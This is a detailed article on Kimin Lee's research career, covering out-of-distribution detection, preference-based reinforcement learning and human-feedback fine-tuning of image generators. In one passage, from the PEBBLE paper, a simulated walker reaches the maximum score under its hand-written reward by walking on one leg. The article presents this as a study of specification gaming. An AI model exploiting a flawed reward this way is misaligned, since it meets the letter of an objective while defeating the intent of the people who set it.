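# Kimin Lee: career and research, from a KAIST doctorate to a KAIST professorship

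## Career path and doctoral research at KAIST, to 2020

Kimin Lee (이기민) is a machine learning researcher at KAIST, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology in Daejeon. Lee earned a doctorate there in 2020 in Jinwoo Shin's group, then went to the University of California, Berkeley, as a postdoctoral fellow hosted by the reinforcement learning researcher Pieter Abbeel. Lee next moved to Google Research, and later returned to KAIST as an assistant professor in the Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI. Jian Kim, a student intern there, gives the name of Lee's current group as Rise Lab.

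The order of posts comes from ALIN Lab's *Members*, the web page on which Shin's group lists its alumni. It gives no years after the doctorate, and the start dates of the Google and KAIST posts have not been established. Lee was at KAIST by September 2024, when The Asia Business Daily's English-language report *Coxwave Recruits KAIST Professor Lee Ki-min* covered Lee's appointment as an adviser to Coxwave, which sells a platform for analysing AI products. The newspaper calls Lee an associate professor, but KAIST's *Researcher Page* lists Lee as 조교수, assistant professor, and the university is the better authority on its own staff. The article also mistakes the name of the graduate school for a "Professor Jae-Cheol Kim" under whom Lee works, so "associate" seems most likely to be a translation error. KAIST's page is undated, so Lee may have been promoted since then.

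Lee's best-known doctoral work deals with the problem that image classifiers can give confident answers about pictures unlike any in their training data.

### How a classifier becomes confident about the unfamiliar

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. Its layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into one score per class. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 5 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse become probabilities of about 97.6% for cat and 2.4% for dog and horse combined.

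This calculation doesn't include a check on whether the picture shows an animal at all. The probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, there is no entry for "none of these", and only the differences between scores matter. Confidence can even rise with distance from the training data. Leaving aside the constant terms, doubling every feature doubles every score, and the doubled scores of 10, 2 and 0 give cat a probability of 99.96%. A strange picture whose features lie far out in the cat direction therefore gets a higher cat probability than a picture of an ordinary cat.

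Researchers call such a picture an out-of-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that was not in the training data. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2016 that a network trained on handwritten digits could assign 91% probability to a digit when given random noise. They also proposed a simple detector that flags an input if its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold, and this became the baseline for later work. ODIN, a 2017 method by Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant, improved on the baseline by rescaling the scores and making a small, calculated change to the image before applying the threshold.

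The detection rates below all come from the usual test of a detector. Each is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector catches when its threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass. The familiar images come from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, or from SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. The unfamiliar images come from a different collection, often LSUN (scenes such as rooms) or TinyImageNet (objects in 200 classes).

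### Changing the training: the confidence loss

Both detectors work on a classifier that has already been trained, so they fail if it gives familiar and unfamiliar pictures similar probabilities. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) changed how the classifier is trained in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Kimin Lee wrote the paper with Shin, Honglak Lee of the University of Michigan and Google Brain, and Kibok Lee, also of Michigan. They presented the problem as one of AI safety, with the example of a lock that opens when a neural network recognises a user's gaze and iris.

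Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The method adds another term:

loss = −log P(correct label | familiar image) + β · KL(U ‖ P(label | unfamiliar image))

Here U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, β sets the weight of the new term, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With two classes, the divergence is about 1.61 for an output of 99% and 1% on an unfamiliar image, 0.02 for 60% and 40%, and zero for an even split. The network thus learns to spread its probability evenly across the classes for unfamiliar images while still learning the labels of familiar ones. Lee had already used a similar term for another purpose in *Confident Multiple Choice Learning* (2017), written with Changho Hwang,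 KyoungSoo Park and Shin.

The unfamiliar images are hard to choose because no collection can cover everything a classifier was not trained on. In a toy problem with two clusters of points on a plane, Lee and colleagues found that unfamiliar examples near the edge of the familiar data helped more than examples scattered far away. When they drew 100 "unfamiliar" training points from the whole plane, a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident in areas around the clusters. When they instead drew the 100 points from a square 40 units wide, closer to the clusters, it was confident only on the clusters and uncertain everywhere else.

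To produce such examples, they adapted a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. Normally the generator is trained only to make images that pass for real data. In this version its loss also includes the KL term, which is small where the classifier is unsure. The discriminator draws the generator's output towards the training images, while the KL term pushes it out of the region where the classifier is confident, so the output settles at the thinly populated boundary of the familiar data. Each round of training updates the discriminator and generator, then updates the classifier on real images and the generator's current output.

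The experiments show why the generator was necessary. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar training examples, the new loss alone raised a house-number classifier's detection rate for LSUN scenes, which it had not seen in training, from 46.3% to 100%. Accuracy on the original task rose slightly, from 93.8% to 94.2%. But a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as the unfamiliar examples learned to detect only that kind of image. It caught 99.8% of house numbers, while its detection rate for LSUN fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. With generated boundary images, the LSUN detection rate was 39.1% for the CIFAR-10 classifier and 98.9% for the house-number classifier.

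So even the improved CIFAR-10 classifier accepted about six in ten LSUN scenes as familiar. The team also still used unfamiliar examples for tuning, taking 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection to choose β and other training settings, and it reported the best test result for each method. These choices make the figures somewhat optimistic for a system that will face unanticipated inputs.

### Measuring distance: the Mahalanobis detector

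In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), the same four researchers no longer retrained the classifier. They took an existing one and measured how far an input's features lie from those of the training images.

Lee and colleagues started from a link between softmax and the Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. If the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with a different centre for each class but the same shape, then the class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. A softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian, so the researchers treated the idea that they are as a hypothesis. They supported it by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest cloud, which matched the accuracy of the original softmax layer.

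The basic procedure has two steps. For each class c, average the features f(x) of its training images to get the centre μ_c, and compute one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around their own centres, pooled over all classes. Then score a new input x by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre, with a minus sign so that a higher score means more familiar:

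M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Unlike ordinary distance, the Mahalanobis distance is measured in units of the data's own spread. In an example with two features, class A is centred at (0, 0) and class B at (8, 0), and both classes have a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. Inputs at (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the centre of A in ordinary distance.

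- For (3, 0), the squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/2² = 2.25 to A and 5²/2² = 6.25 to B. The score is −2.25, an unremarkable member of A.
- For (0, 3), it is 3²/0.5² = 36 to A and 8²/2² + 36 = 52 to B. The score is −36. The input lies six standard deviations from the nearest centre.

The matching softmax classifier, with equally common classes, is instead more confident about the strange input than the ordinary one. It gives class A a probability of about 88% at (3, 0) and 99.97% at (0, 3), because its output depends only on half the difference between the two distances, which is 2 for the ordinary input and 8 for the strange one. The vertical offset of 36 appears in both distances, so it cancels. The Mahalanobis score keeps that offset, which is the information a detector needs.

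The method also includes two refinements. The first, based on an idea from ODIN, shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The second repeats the calculation at several layers of the network, because early layers, which respond to simple visual patterns, often separated the two groups better than the last layer. The final score is a weighted sum of the layers' scores. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, sets the weights using a validation set of familiar and unfamiliar examples.

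A test on a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, shows how much each part contributes. The softmax baseline caught 32.5% of the house numbers, and ODIN caught 86.6%. The Mahalanobis distance alone caught 54.5%. Shifting the pixels raised that to 92.3%, combining layers without the shift raised it to 91.5%, and doing both raised it to 96.4%. The distance alone therefore beat the softmax baseline, but it beat ODIN only with these additions, which need tuning.

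The detector also caught adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier err. The team measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen normal image scores as more normal than a randomly chosen altered one. Guessing gives 50%. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the Mahalanobis method scored 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for the best earlier measure, local intrinsic dimensionality. When the team tuned the detector only on a much simpler attack, it still scored 93.9%, but its score against another attack, DeepFool, fell from 91.6% to 78.1%. All four attacks in the study targeted only the classifier, which is an easier test than an attacker who knows about the detector and targets both.

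The method can also add a class without retraining the network, because it represents each class only by a centre and a contribution to the shared covariance Σ. It averages the features of the new images to get the centre and updates Σ. Using a network trained on half the CIFAR-100 classes, the method added the other half and scored 40.0% on a combined measure of accuracy on old and new classes. A softmax layer retrained for each new class scored 32.7%.

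### The tuning problem and later repairs

The main objection to these results concerns the validation set. In the headline experiments it held 1,000 images from the very collection that the detector would later have to catch. Someone who deploys a classifier seldom has samples of the surprises to come. Lee and colleagues made this complaint about ODIN themselves, and they ran a fairer comparison in which adversarial versions of familiar images stood in for the unfamiliar ones during tuning. These are the detection rates, in per cent, for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100:

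| Unfamiliar images | Softmax baseline | ODIN, real examples for tuning | Mahalanobis, real examples for tuning | ODIN, adversarial stand-ins | Mahalanobis, adversarial stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 20.3 | 62.7 | 91.9 | 12.2 | 41.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 90.9 | 33.5 | 70.3 |
| LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 90.9 | 31.6 | 56.6 |

The Mahalanobis method keeps its lead over ODIN when both have the same information, but its scores fall without real unfamiliar examples. The LSUN result featured in the paper's introduction drops from 90.9% to 56.6%. The paper also states that the method without such examples beats ODIN with them, but on house numbers it scores 41.9% against ODIN's 62.7%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the drop was much smaller for LSUN (98.9% to 98.1%) but still large for house numbers (96.4% to 75.8%).

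Other researchers were also trying to avoid the same problem. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) trains a network to output a confidence estimate alongside its label, and calibrates the detector on familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. These images take no extra effort to collect, and using them doesn't require guessing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

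Mahalanobis distance also works less well on near misses, such as an animal of a species absent from the training data. Jie Ren, Stanislav Fort and colleagues analysed this weakness in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). A near miss shares most of its features with the familiar classes. The distance adds up deviations in every direction, including the many that don't help tell classes apart, and variation in those directions can obscure the few that matter. Their fix fits one more Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the labels, and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class, which cancels whatever the two distances have in common.

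*Mahalanobis++* (2025), by Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein, re-examined the Gaussian assumption. The 2018 method worked well on some modern image networks and badly on others, and they traced this to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary far more than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. Scaling every feature vector to length one before fitting the Gaussians made the results better and more consistent across dozens of networks. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, still using class centres, a shared covariance and the distance to the nearest class.

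### From images to agents

Lee also worked on unfamiliar inputs with researchers outside Shin's group, writing *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) with Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika. Pre-training means training a network on a large general collection before training it further on a narrower task, a step called fine-tuning. Earlier work had suggested that pre-training often saves time without making the final classifier more accurate. The three found other benefits, which accuracy on clean test images does not measure. Pre-trained networks were more robust to adversarial images and to wrong labels in the training data, and their confidence was a more reliable sign of both their own errors and unfamiliar inputs.

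*Network Randomization* (2020), again written with Kibok Lee, Shin and Honglak Lee, extended the question to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. At each step it observes its surroundings and acts, and the training algorithm receives a reward that measures how well things went. The system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions and is usually a neural network. In a video game, the observation may be the screen, the action a button press and the reward the points scored.

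A policy trained on one set of screens can fail when the background or colours change, even though the game is the same. The earlier remedy for image classifiers was to flag unfamiliar inputs, but an agent in the middle of a task has to act on them, so the 2020 method trains policies to cope with them. It places a small extra layer with random weights in front of the policy network and redraws those weights repeatedly during training, which changes the colours and textures of the scene but largely preserves its shapes and layout. An added loss term trains the policy network to compute similar features for the original and altered screens. At test time, the agent can average its decision over several random versions of what it observes. The team tested the method in a two-dimensional platform game, three-dimensional mazes and simulated robot control, and its agents did better in scenes that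 looked unfamiliar than agents trained with the usual ways of varying images.

In all these tasks, the game or simulator supplied the reward. For many useful behaviours nobody can write down such a reward, and at Berkeley Lee turned to preference-based RL, which learns a reward from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. The Korean collaboration also continued. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Shin, Honglak Lee and Abbeel as co-authors of a 2023 paper by Lee on preference-based RL.

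## Postdoctoral work at Berkeley: learning a reward from human comparisons

A hand-written reward is easy to get wrong. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained an agent on the standard reward for a simulated two-legged walker, and the agent reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. Some rewards also need special equipment, such as a thermal camera to detect whether a robot has poured a drink.

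A person could score the agent instead, but RL can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues solved this by training a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments to predict how highly people would rate a behaviour, and using its predictions as the agent's reward. Lee's work at Berkeley started from this method.

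The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts and learns from the predicted rewards. A person compares pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one in each pair. The reward model trains on all the choices so far. Christiano and colleagues asked for choices instead of numerical scores because people were more consistent when choosing. People judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 of these choices came close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward.

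### The preference model

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into a prediction about what a person will choose. The 2017 method and most of Lee's later work use this one:

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. The formula is the softmax function again, with two clips in place of the classes. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

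Suppose the predicted rewards sum to 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B. Then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and the predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. If the teacher flips one answer in ten by accident, the chance that the teacher answers A falls to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 0.68.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for error slightly differently, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. This matters most when one clip is much better than the other. If the clips' rewards sum to 10 and 0, the plain formula gives a 99.995% chance that a person picks the better clip, which leaves almost no room for mistakes, while the adjusted formula gives 95%.

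Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example without flips, this loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The less expected answer, B, therefore produces a stronger correction, which lowers the predicted rewards in clip A and raises those in clip B. It is impossible to tell from one answer which moment of a clip led to the choice, but over hundreds of answers, training has to produce rewards for individual steps that explain all the choices together.

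### PEBBLE: getting more from each answer

The reward model keeps changing as answers arrive, which makes the agent's task a moving target. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by using on-policy algorithms, which learn from the current policy's recent experience and then discard it. That is safe but wasteful. Lee and Laura Smith, who contributed equally to PEBBLE, wanted to reuse old experience, and they designed the method with Abbeel around five steps:

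1. **Explore without feedback.** For the first 10,000 steps the agent gets no human input. It earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, which the method measures as the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest earlier state. An untrained agent only twitches at random, and a person learns little from comparing two clips of twitching. After exploration the clips show different and more coherent movements.
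2. **Choose the questions.** The method draws many pairs of clips and keeps those on which the reward model is least certain, with a predicted preference near 50%. A variant picks the pairs on which three separately trained reward models disagree most.
3. **Learn the reward.** A teacher answers, and the reward models train on the preference formula.
4. **Relabel the past.** The method goes through the agent's stored experience and replaces every old predicted reward with the new model's prediction.
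5. **Train the policy.** Soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from old experience, updates the policy. The agent collects more experience, and the method returns to step 2.

Relabelling matters because each stored record contains a reward as well as a state and an action. Suppose an early reward model gave 0.8 to a step in which the robot lunged forward and fell. After more answers, the improved model gives the same step −0.5. Without relabelling, the algorithm would keep learning from the old record that the lunge was good. On a simulated four-legged robot with 1,400 answers, relabelling alone improved performance substantially, and the exploration phase improved it further.

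*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), identifies the high resource demands of relabelling as PEBBLE's main limitation. Relabelling uses computing time, however, and PEBBLE was designed to save human time.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE mainly on three simulated walking and running tasks and six simulated robot-arm tasks. The teacher was a script that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, which the agent did not have access to. On the walking and running tasks, PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 answers. With 1,400, it matched soft actor-critic trained directly on the true reward. Their updated version of the 2017 method received up to 2,100 answers and still fell short of the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in all six arm tasks.

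Small trials with human teachers followed. A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 answers, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200 answers, and the two-legged walker learned to use both legs from another 200. No trial took more than an hour of human time. The teachers were the researchers, and the evidence is mainly videos, so the trials show that such teaching is possible but give little evidence of how reliably it would work for someone else.

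The low counts also don't hold for every task. Lee's group later gave PEBBLE as many as 10,000 answers in experiments on opening a drawer. A person would need between 8 and 14 hours to give that many, at the three to five seconds per answer that Christiano and colleagues measured.

### B-Pref: teachers with faults

A scripted teacher that is never wrong makes experiments quick and easy to score, but people make errors. *B-Pref* (2021), by Lee, Smith, Anca Dragan and Abbeel, introduced a benchmark built around this problem. It has two walking tasks, two robot-arm tasks and six simulated teachers, five of which each depart from perfect answers in one way. In the last column of the table, the sums of 3 and 2 from the earlier example now stand for true rewards.

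| Teacher | How it answers | Chance of choosing the better clip |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always chooses the clip with the higher true reward | 100% |
| Stochastic | Chooses at random with the odds given by the preference formula | 73% |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, then flips one answer in ten | 90% |
| Skip | Answers like Oracle, but refuses if both clips are poor | 100% if it answers |
| Equal | Answers like Oracle, but declares a tie if the sums are close | 100% unless it declares a tie |
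| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | Depends on when the rewards came |

The 0.68 in the earlier example combines the faults of Stochastic and Mistake, which the benchmark tests separately. For Myopic, a step's weight falls by 10% for each step back from the end, so the first step in a 50-step clip counts for about 0.6% as much as the last.

Earlier studies, including PEBBLE, had used the Oracle teacher for their main comparisons. On B-Pref, both PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method did fairly well with teachers whose answers were correct, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. An error rate of one in ten was enough to undo much of the apparent progress. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that trains the model towards 95% certainty in each answer instead of 100%, helped only slightly.

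Teachers that skipped questions or declared ties did no such damage, and on the four-legged robot they were more useful than Oracle. This may be because a forced choice between two almost equal clips trains the reward model to score one higher when the difference hardly matters.

Lee and colleagues also used the benchmark to check design choices. Asking about uncertain pairs worked better than asking about random ones on the four-legged robot. Choosing pairs to cover as many situations as possible was no better than choosing them at random. Asking more questions early or late in training made little difference.

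### Three extensions

Two papers in 2022 tried to reduce the number of answers further, and a third in 2023 changed the preference model itself.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also used clips that no teacher had judged. If the reward model is very confident about which of two such clips a person would prefer, SURF trains on the model's prediction as if it were a real answer. The threshold is 99% or 99.9% depending on the task, which in the preference formula means a difference of about 4.6 or 6.9 between the two sums. SURF also cuts shorter pieces from judged clips, assuming that the preference stays the same. On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, it matched training on the true reward with 400 answers, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500.

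A reward model that learns from its own predictions can reinforce its errors, and lowering the threshold to 95% hurt performance in a walking task. Cutting clips is also risky because it can remove the moment that the teacher based the choice on.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, changed where the agent goes. PEBBLE's exploration phase seeks out unfamiliar states whether or not they have anything to do with the task. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus throughout training for actions on which the three reward models disagree:

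total reward = average prediction + β · standard deviation of the predictions

If the three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for an action, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. If all three predict 0.5, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero, so there is no bonus. The bonus leads the agent to gather experience where the teacher's wishes are still unclear. Its weight β starts at 0.05 and shrinks during training, so the agent increasingly favors actions with a high average prediction.

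With 500 answers on a door-closing task, RUNE raised PEBBLE's average success rate from 80% to 100%. Each method had only five runs, and one complete failure among PEBBLE's five would produce the reported spread. RUNE also did better in most of the other comparisons, which is stronger evidence of a benefit than this one result. *UBP2* (2026) extends the idea by having the agent plan ahead using uncertainty about the environment and future returns as well as the reward. In most tasks it succeeded earlier than methods that do not seek out uncertainty.

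Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned two assumptions in the preference formula. It adds up rewards that each depend only on the current state and action, and it gives every moment of a clip the same weight. People judge differently. A robot that makes steady progress and then falls on its back has failed, and the fall outweighs the progress. The new model replaces the plain sum with a weighted one:

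R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Here each reward r depends on everything in the clip up to that step, each weight w depends on the whole clip, and H is the number of steps. A transformer, the type of network used in current language models, computes the rewards and weights. In a recorded clip of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over.

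The researchers tested the model in offline RL, in which an agent learns only from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The new model and the standard one were trained on the same human answers. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance, agents in the maze tasks averaged 49 with the new model, 20 with the standard one and 59 with the tasks' own reward.

### Do simulated teachers represent people?

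The main objection to this body of work is that most of its evidence comes from scripted teachers and small simulated robots. The most direct evidence for this objection is in *Preference Transformer*, where Kim and colleagues compared scripted answers with their own and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one pair of clips, the script selected the robot that was closer to the goal, although it was lying on its back, while the human teacher selected the one still on its feet.

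The choice of teacher also changed which method looked best. These are the average scores on the walking and hopping tasks:

| Reward model | Scripted teacher | Human teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| With memory of earlier steps, but equal weights | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Preference Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |

Scores on the hopping tasks varied widely between runs, so the exact order is uncertain. Even so, a researcher with only the scripted results would have little reason to choose the model that did best with people. Kim and colleagues concluded that benchmarks with synthetic answers, including B-Pref, may not be enough.

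Simulated teachers are practical because researchers who compare many methods over ten runs each can't ask people for every answer, and because a known true reward gives an exact measure of success. B-Pref was meant to make the simulation more realistic, but all its teachers start from the true reward and then add noise, ties, refusals or short-sightedness. None of these changes reproduces the disagreement of the person who preferred the upright robot, who had made no error and had noticed something that the written reward left out.

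The 2017 experiments are more reassuring, because most of the teachers were contractors who knew nothing about the method. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On one task they were better, apparently because the instructions told people to favour a robot that stayed upright. However, each human result came from a single run. In PEBBLE and *Preference Transformer*, the human teachers were the researchers themselves. Kim and colleagues defended this by arguing that control tasks need expert judgment and that crowdworkers' answers can be noisy, but B-Pref had shown that these methods struggle with noisy answers.

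The offline tests have a separate problem. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings on D4RL, the collection that supplied the maze, walking and hopping data for *Preference Transformer*. Offline algorithms can produce good policies on D4RL even when the reward is random or always zero, because they tend to stay close to the recorded behaviour. Some of the 2023 results fit this criticism. On one walking dataset, all three reward models scored between 108 and 111 and the task's own reward scored 108, so the test did not show which was better. The maze results are harder to dismiss, because there would not have been a gap of 49 to 20 if the reward made no difference. Choi and colleagues built new datasets on which the reward matters more, and found that existing offline methods could not learn many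 of the tasks properly even with a large number of answers.

Although these tasks were small, the preference formula has since worked on much larger ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the wider family of methods that train models on a reward learned from human judgments, uses the same kind of comparison to train language models. That success is stronger evidence for the 2017 approach than for PEBBLE's additions, which address the difficulty of training a robot that must gather its own experience.

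### Co-authors and other work

Much of this research was a collaboration between Abbeel's group at Berkeley and Shin's at KAIST. Smith, Xinran Liang and Katherine Shu were at Berkeley, while Jongjin Park, Younggyo Seo and Changyeon Kim were at KAIST. Seo also led *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021), which Lee co-authored. Its method rewards agents for visiting varied states when they see only images.

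Lee also co-authored two papers outside preference learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), led by Michael Laskin, showed that simple changes to an agent's observations, such as random cropping, help it learn from less experience and perform better in new surroundings. *Decision Transformer* (2021), led by Lili Chen and Kevin Lu, treats RL as sequence prediction, with a transformer predicting the next action from the desired total reward and the events so far. *Preference Transformer*, which used a transformer to model the reward, lists Lee at Google Research, so Lee had moved there by March 2023.

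## Google Research: human feedback for image generators

At Google, Lee used reward models to train image generators, programs that make a picture from a written prompt. The main test case was Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Its pictures could look convincing but fail to match the prompt. If asked for four wolves, it might draw three, and if asked for a green rabbit, it might draw an ordinary rabbit on a green background. Such a model learns from captioned pictures on the web, and this training doesn't check whether it draws the right number of objects.

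In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people check 27,528 images from a text-to-image model. These reviewers judged only 34% of the images good when the prompt specified a number, compared with 70% for a colour and 67% for a background.

Lee's co-authors at Google on this February 2023 study were Moonkyung Ryu, Craig Boutilier, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Shixiang Shane Gu. The co-authors at Berkeley were Hao Liu, Olivia Watkins, Yuqing Du and Abbeel.

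### Three stages: judgments, reward model, fine-tuning

The team first built 2,774 prompts from 25 objects, nine colours, eight backgrounds and the numbers one to six. Stable Diffusion made 6 or 60 images for each prompt. Two people marked each image good or bad, depending on whether it matched the prompt, and skipped about 5% as too hard to judge. The prompts were simple enough for yes-or-no judgments, so the team used those instead of the pairwise choices used in the Berkeley work.

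In the second stage, the team trained a reward model to predict these labels. The model combines CLIP, an existing network that turns pictures and texts into comparable lists of numbers, with a small network that outputs a reward between 0 and 1. For pictures marked good, the team also trained it to score the true prompt above false ones written by a program, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for a picture of a red dog. On new prompts, the model predicted which of two images a person would prefer about 80% of the time, more often than CLIP's own similarity score did.

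In the third stage, the team fine-tuned the generator by minimising this loss:

loss = average over generated images of [−r(x, z) · log p(x | z)] + β · average over real images of [−log p(x | z)]

Here x is an image, z its prompt, r the predicted reward and p the probability the generator assigns to the image. A generated image with a reward of 0.9 has nine times the weight of one with 0.1, so the generator learns mostly from its own higher-reward images. The second term, weighted by β, uses 625,000 captioned images from the web to keep the results natural.

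Nine raters then compared the old and new models on 120 prompts, half of them about objects that the feedback had not covered. In 50% of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine found that the new model's images matched the prompt better.

Fine-tuning reduced image quality. Some pictures had garish colours or repeated the object, and pictures for the same prompt sometimes looked too alike. Raters only slightly preferred the original model on quality, with a majority of seven or more favouring it in 15% of comparisons and the new model in 10%. The decline was clearer in FID, an automatic measure that is lower when generated images resemble real ones. FID rose from 14.0 to 26.6 after fine-tuning on the labelled images alone. Adding unlabelled generated images and the real images brought it down to 16.8, still worse than the original. Lee and colleagues suspected that quality fell partly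 because their instructions had asked labellers to judge mainly the match to the prompt.

A simpler use of the reward model did almost as well. The team had the original generator make 16 images per prompt and kept the four with the highest predicted reward. Compared with four random images, these won a two-thirds majority for matching the prompt in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. The fine-tuned model beat this selection method on matching the prompt, 20% to 10%, but lost on quality, 3% to 20%. Most of the benefit therefore came from a good reward model. Fine-tuning mainly removed the need to make 16 images to get four.

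### DPOK: learning from fresh images

The weighted method trains on a fixed set of images from the original model, so it can only imitate the best of what that model already produces. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses RL instead, so the generator learns from images it has just made. Lee and Ying Fan, who was at both Google and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made equal technical contributions. Ryu, Boutilier and Ghavamzadeh took part again. The paper lists Lee at KAIST and Ghavamzadeh at Amazon, with a note that they did the work at Google Research.

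DPOK treats denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt and the current noisy image, the action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the diffusion model. The reward is zero until the last step, when a reward model scores the finished image.

Breaking the process into steps also simplifies the mathematics, because each step draws from a Gaussian distribution, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. The exact probability of a finished image is impractical to calculate because many different paths through the noise can lead to it, so the weighted method has to use an approximation.

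Training minimises this objective:

E[ −α · r(x₀, z) + β · Σₜ KL( p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, z) ‖ p_pre(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, z) ) ]

- z is the prompt, xₜ is the image with t denoising steps left, and x₀ is the finished image.
- r is the reward model's score.
- p_θ is the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, and p_pre is the original model.
- KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the new model's next step and the original's. Σₜ adds this up over all steps.
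- α and β set the weights of the reward and the penalty. In the main experiments they were 10 and 0.01.
- E is the average over prompts and over images that the current model generates.

In each round, the model generates images and the reward model scores them. If an image has a positive score, the update makes every step that led to it more likely, in proportion to the score. If the score is negative, the update makes those steps less likely. The KL term pulls each step back towards the original model.

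An example shows how strong that pull is. Both models add the same amount of random noise at a given step, so the divergence for the step is d²/2, where d is the distance between their predictions in units of that noise. If d is 2 at each of 50 steps, the divergences add up to 100 and the penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Because α is 10, the reward must rise by more than 0.1 to outweigh this penalty.

For a fair comparison, Fan and colleagues gave the weighted method a penalty similar to DPOK's and the same number of images, 20,000. Both methods used ImageReward, a public reward model trained on human assessments. The team trained a separate model for each of four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park" and "A green colored rabbit". DPOK reached a higher reward on all four, and eight raters preferred its images overall for both quality and match to the prompt. The weighted method still often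 produced oversaturated colours, as did DPOK when the team removed its penalty.

In another test, the original model responded to the prompt "Four roses" with pictures related to a whiskey brand of that name. After training with DPOK, it generated flowers, and the average ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

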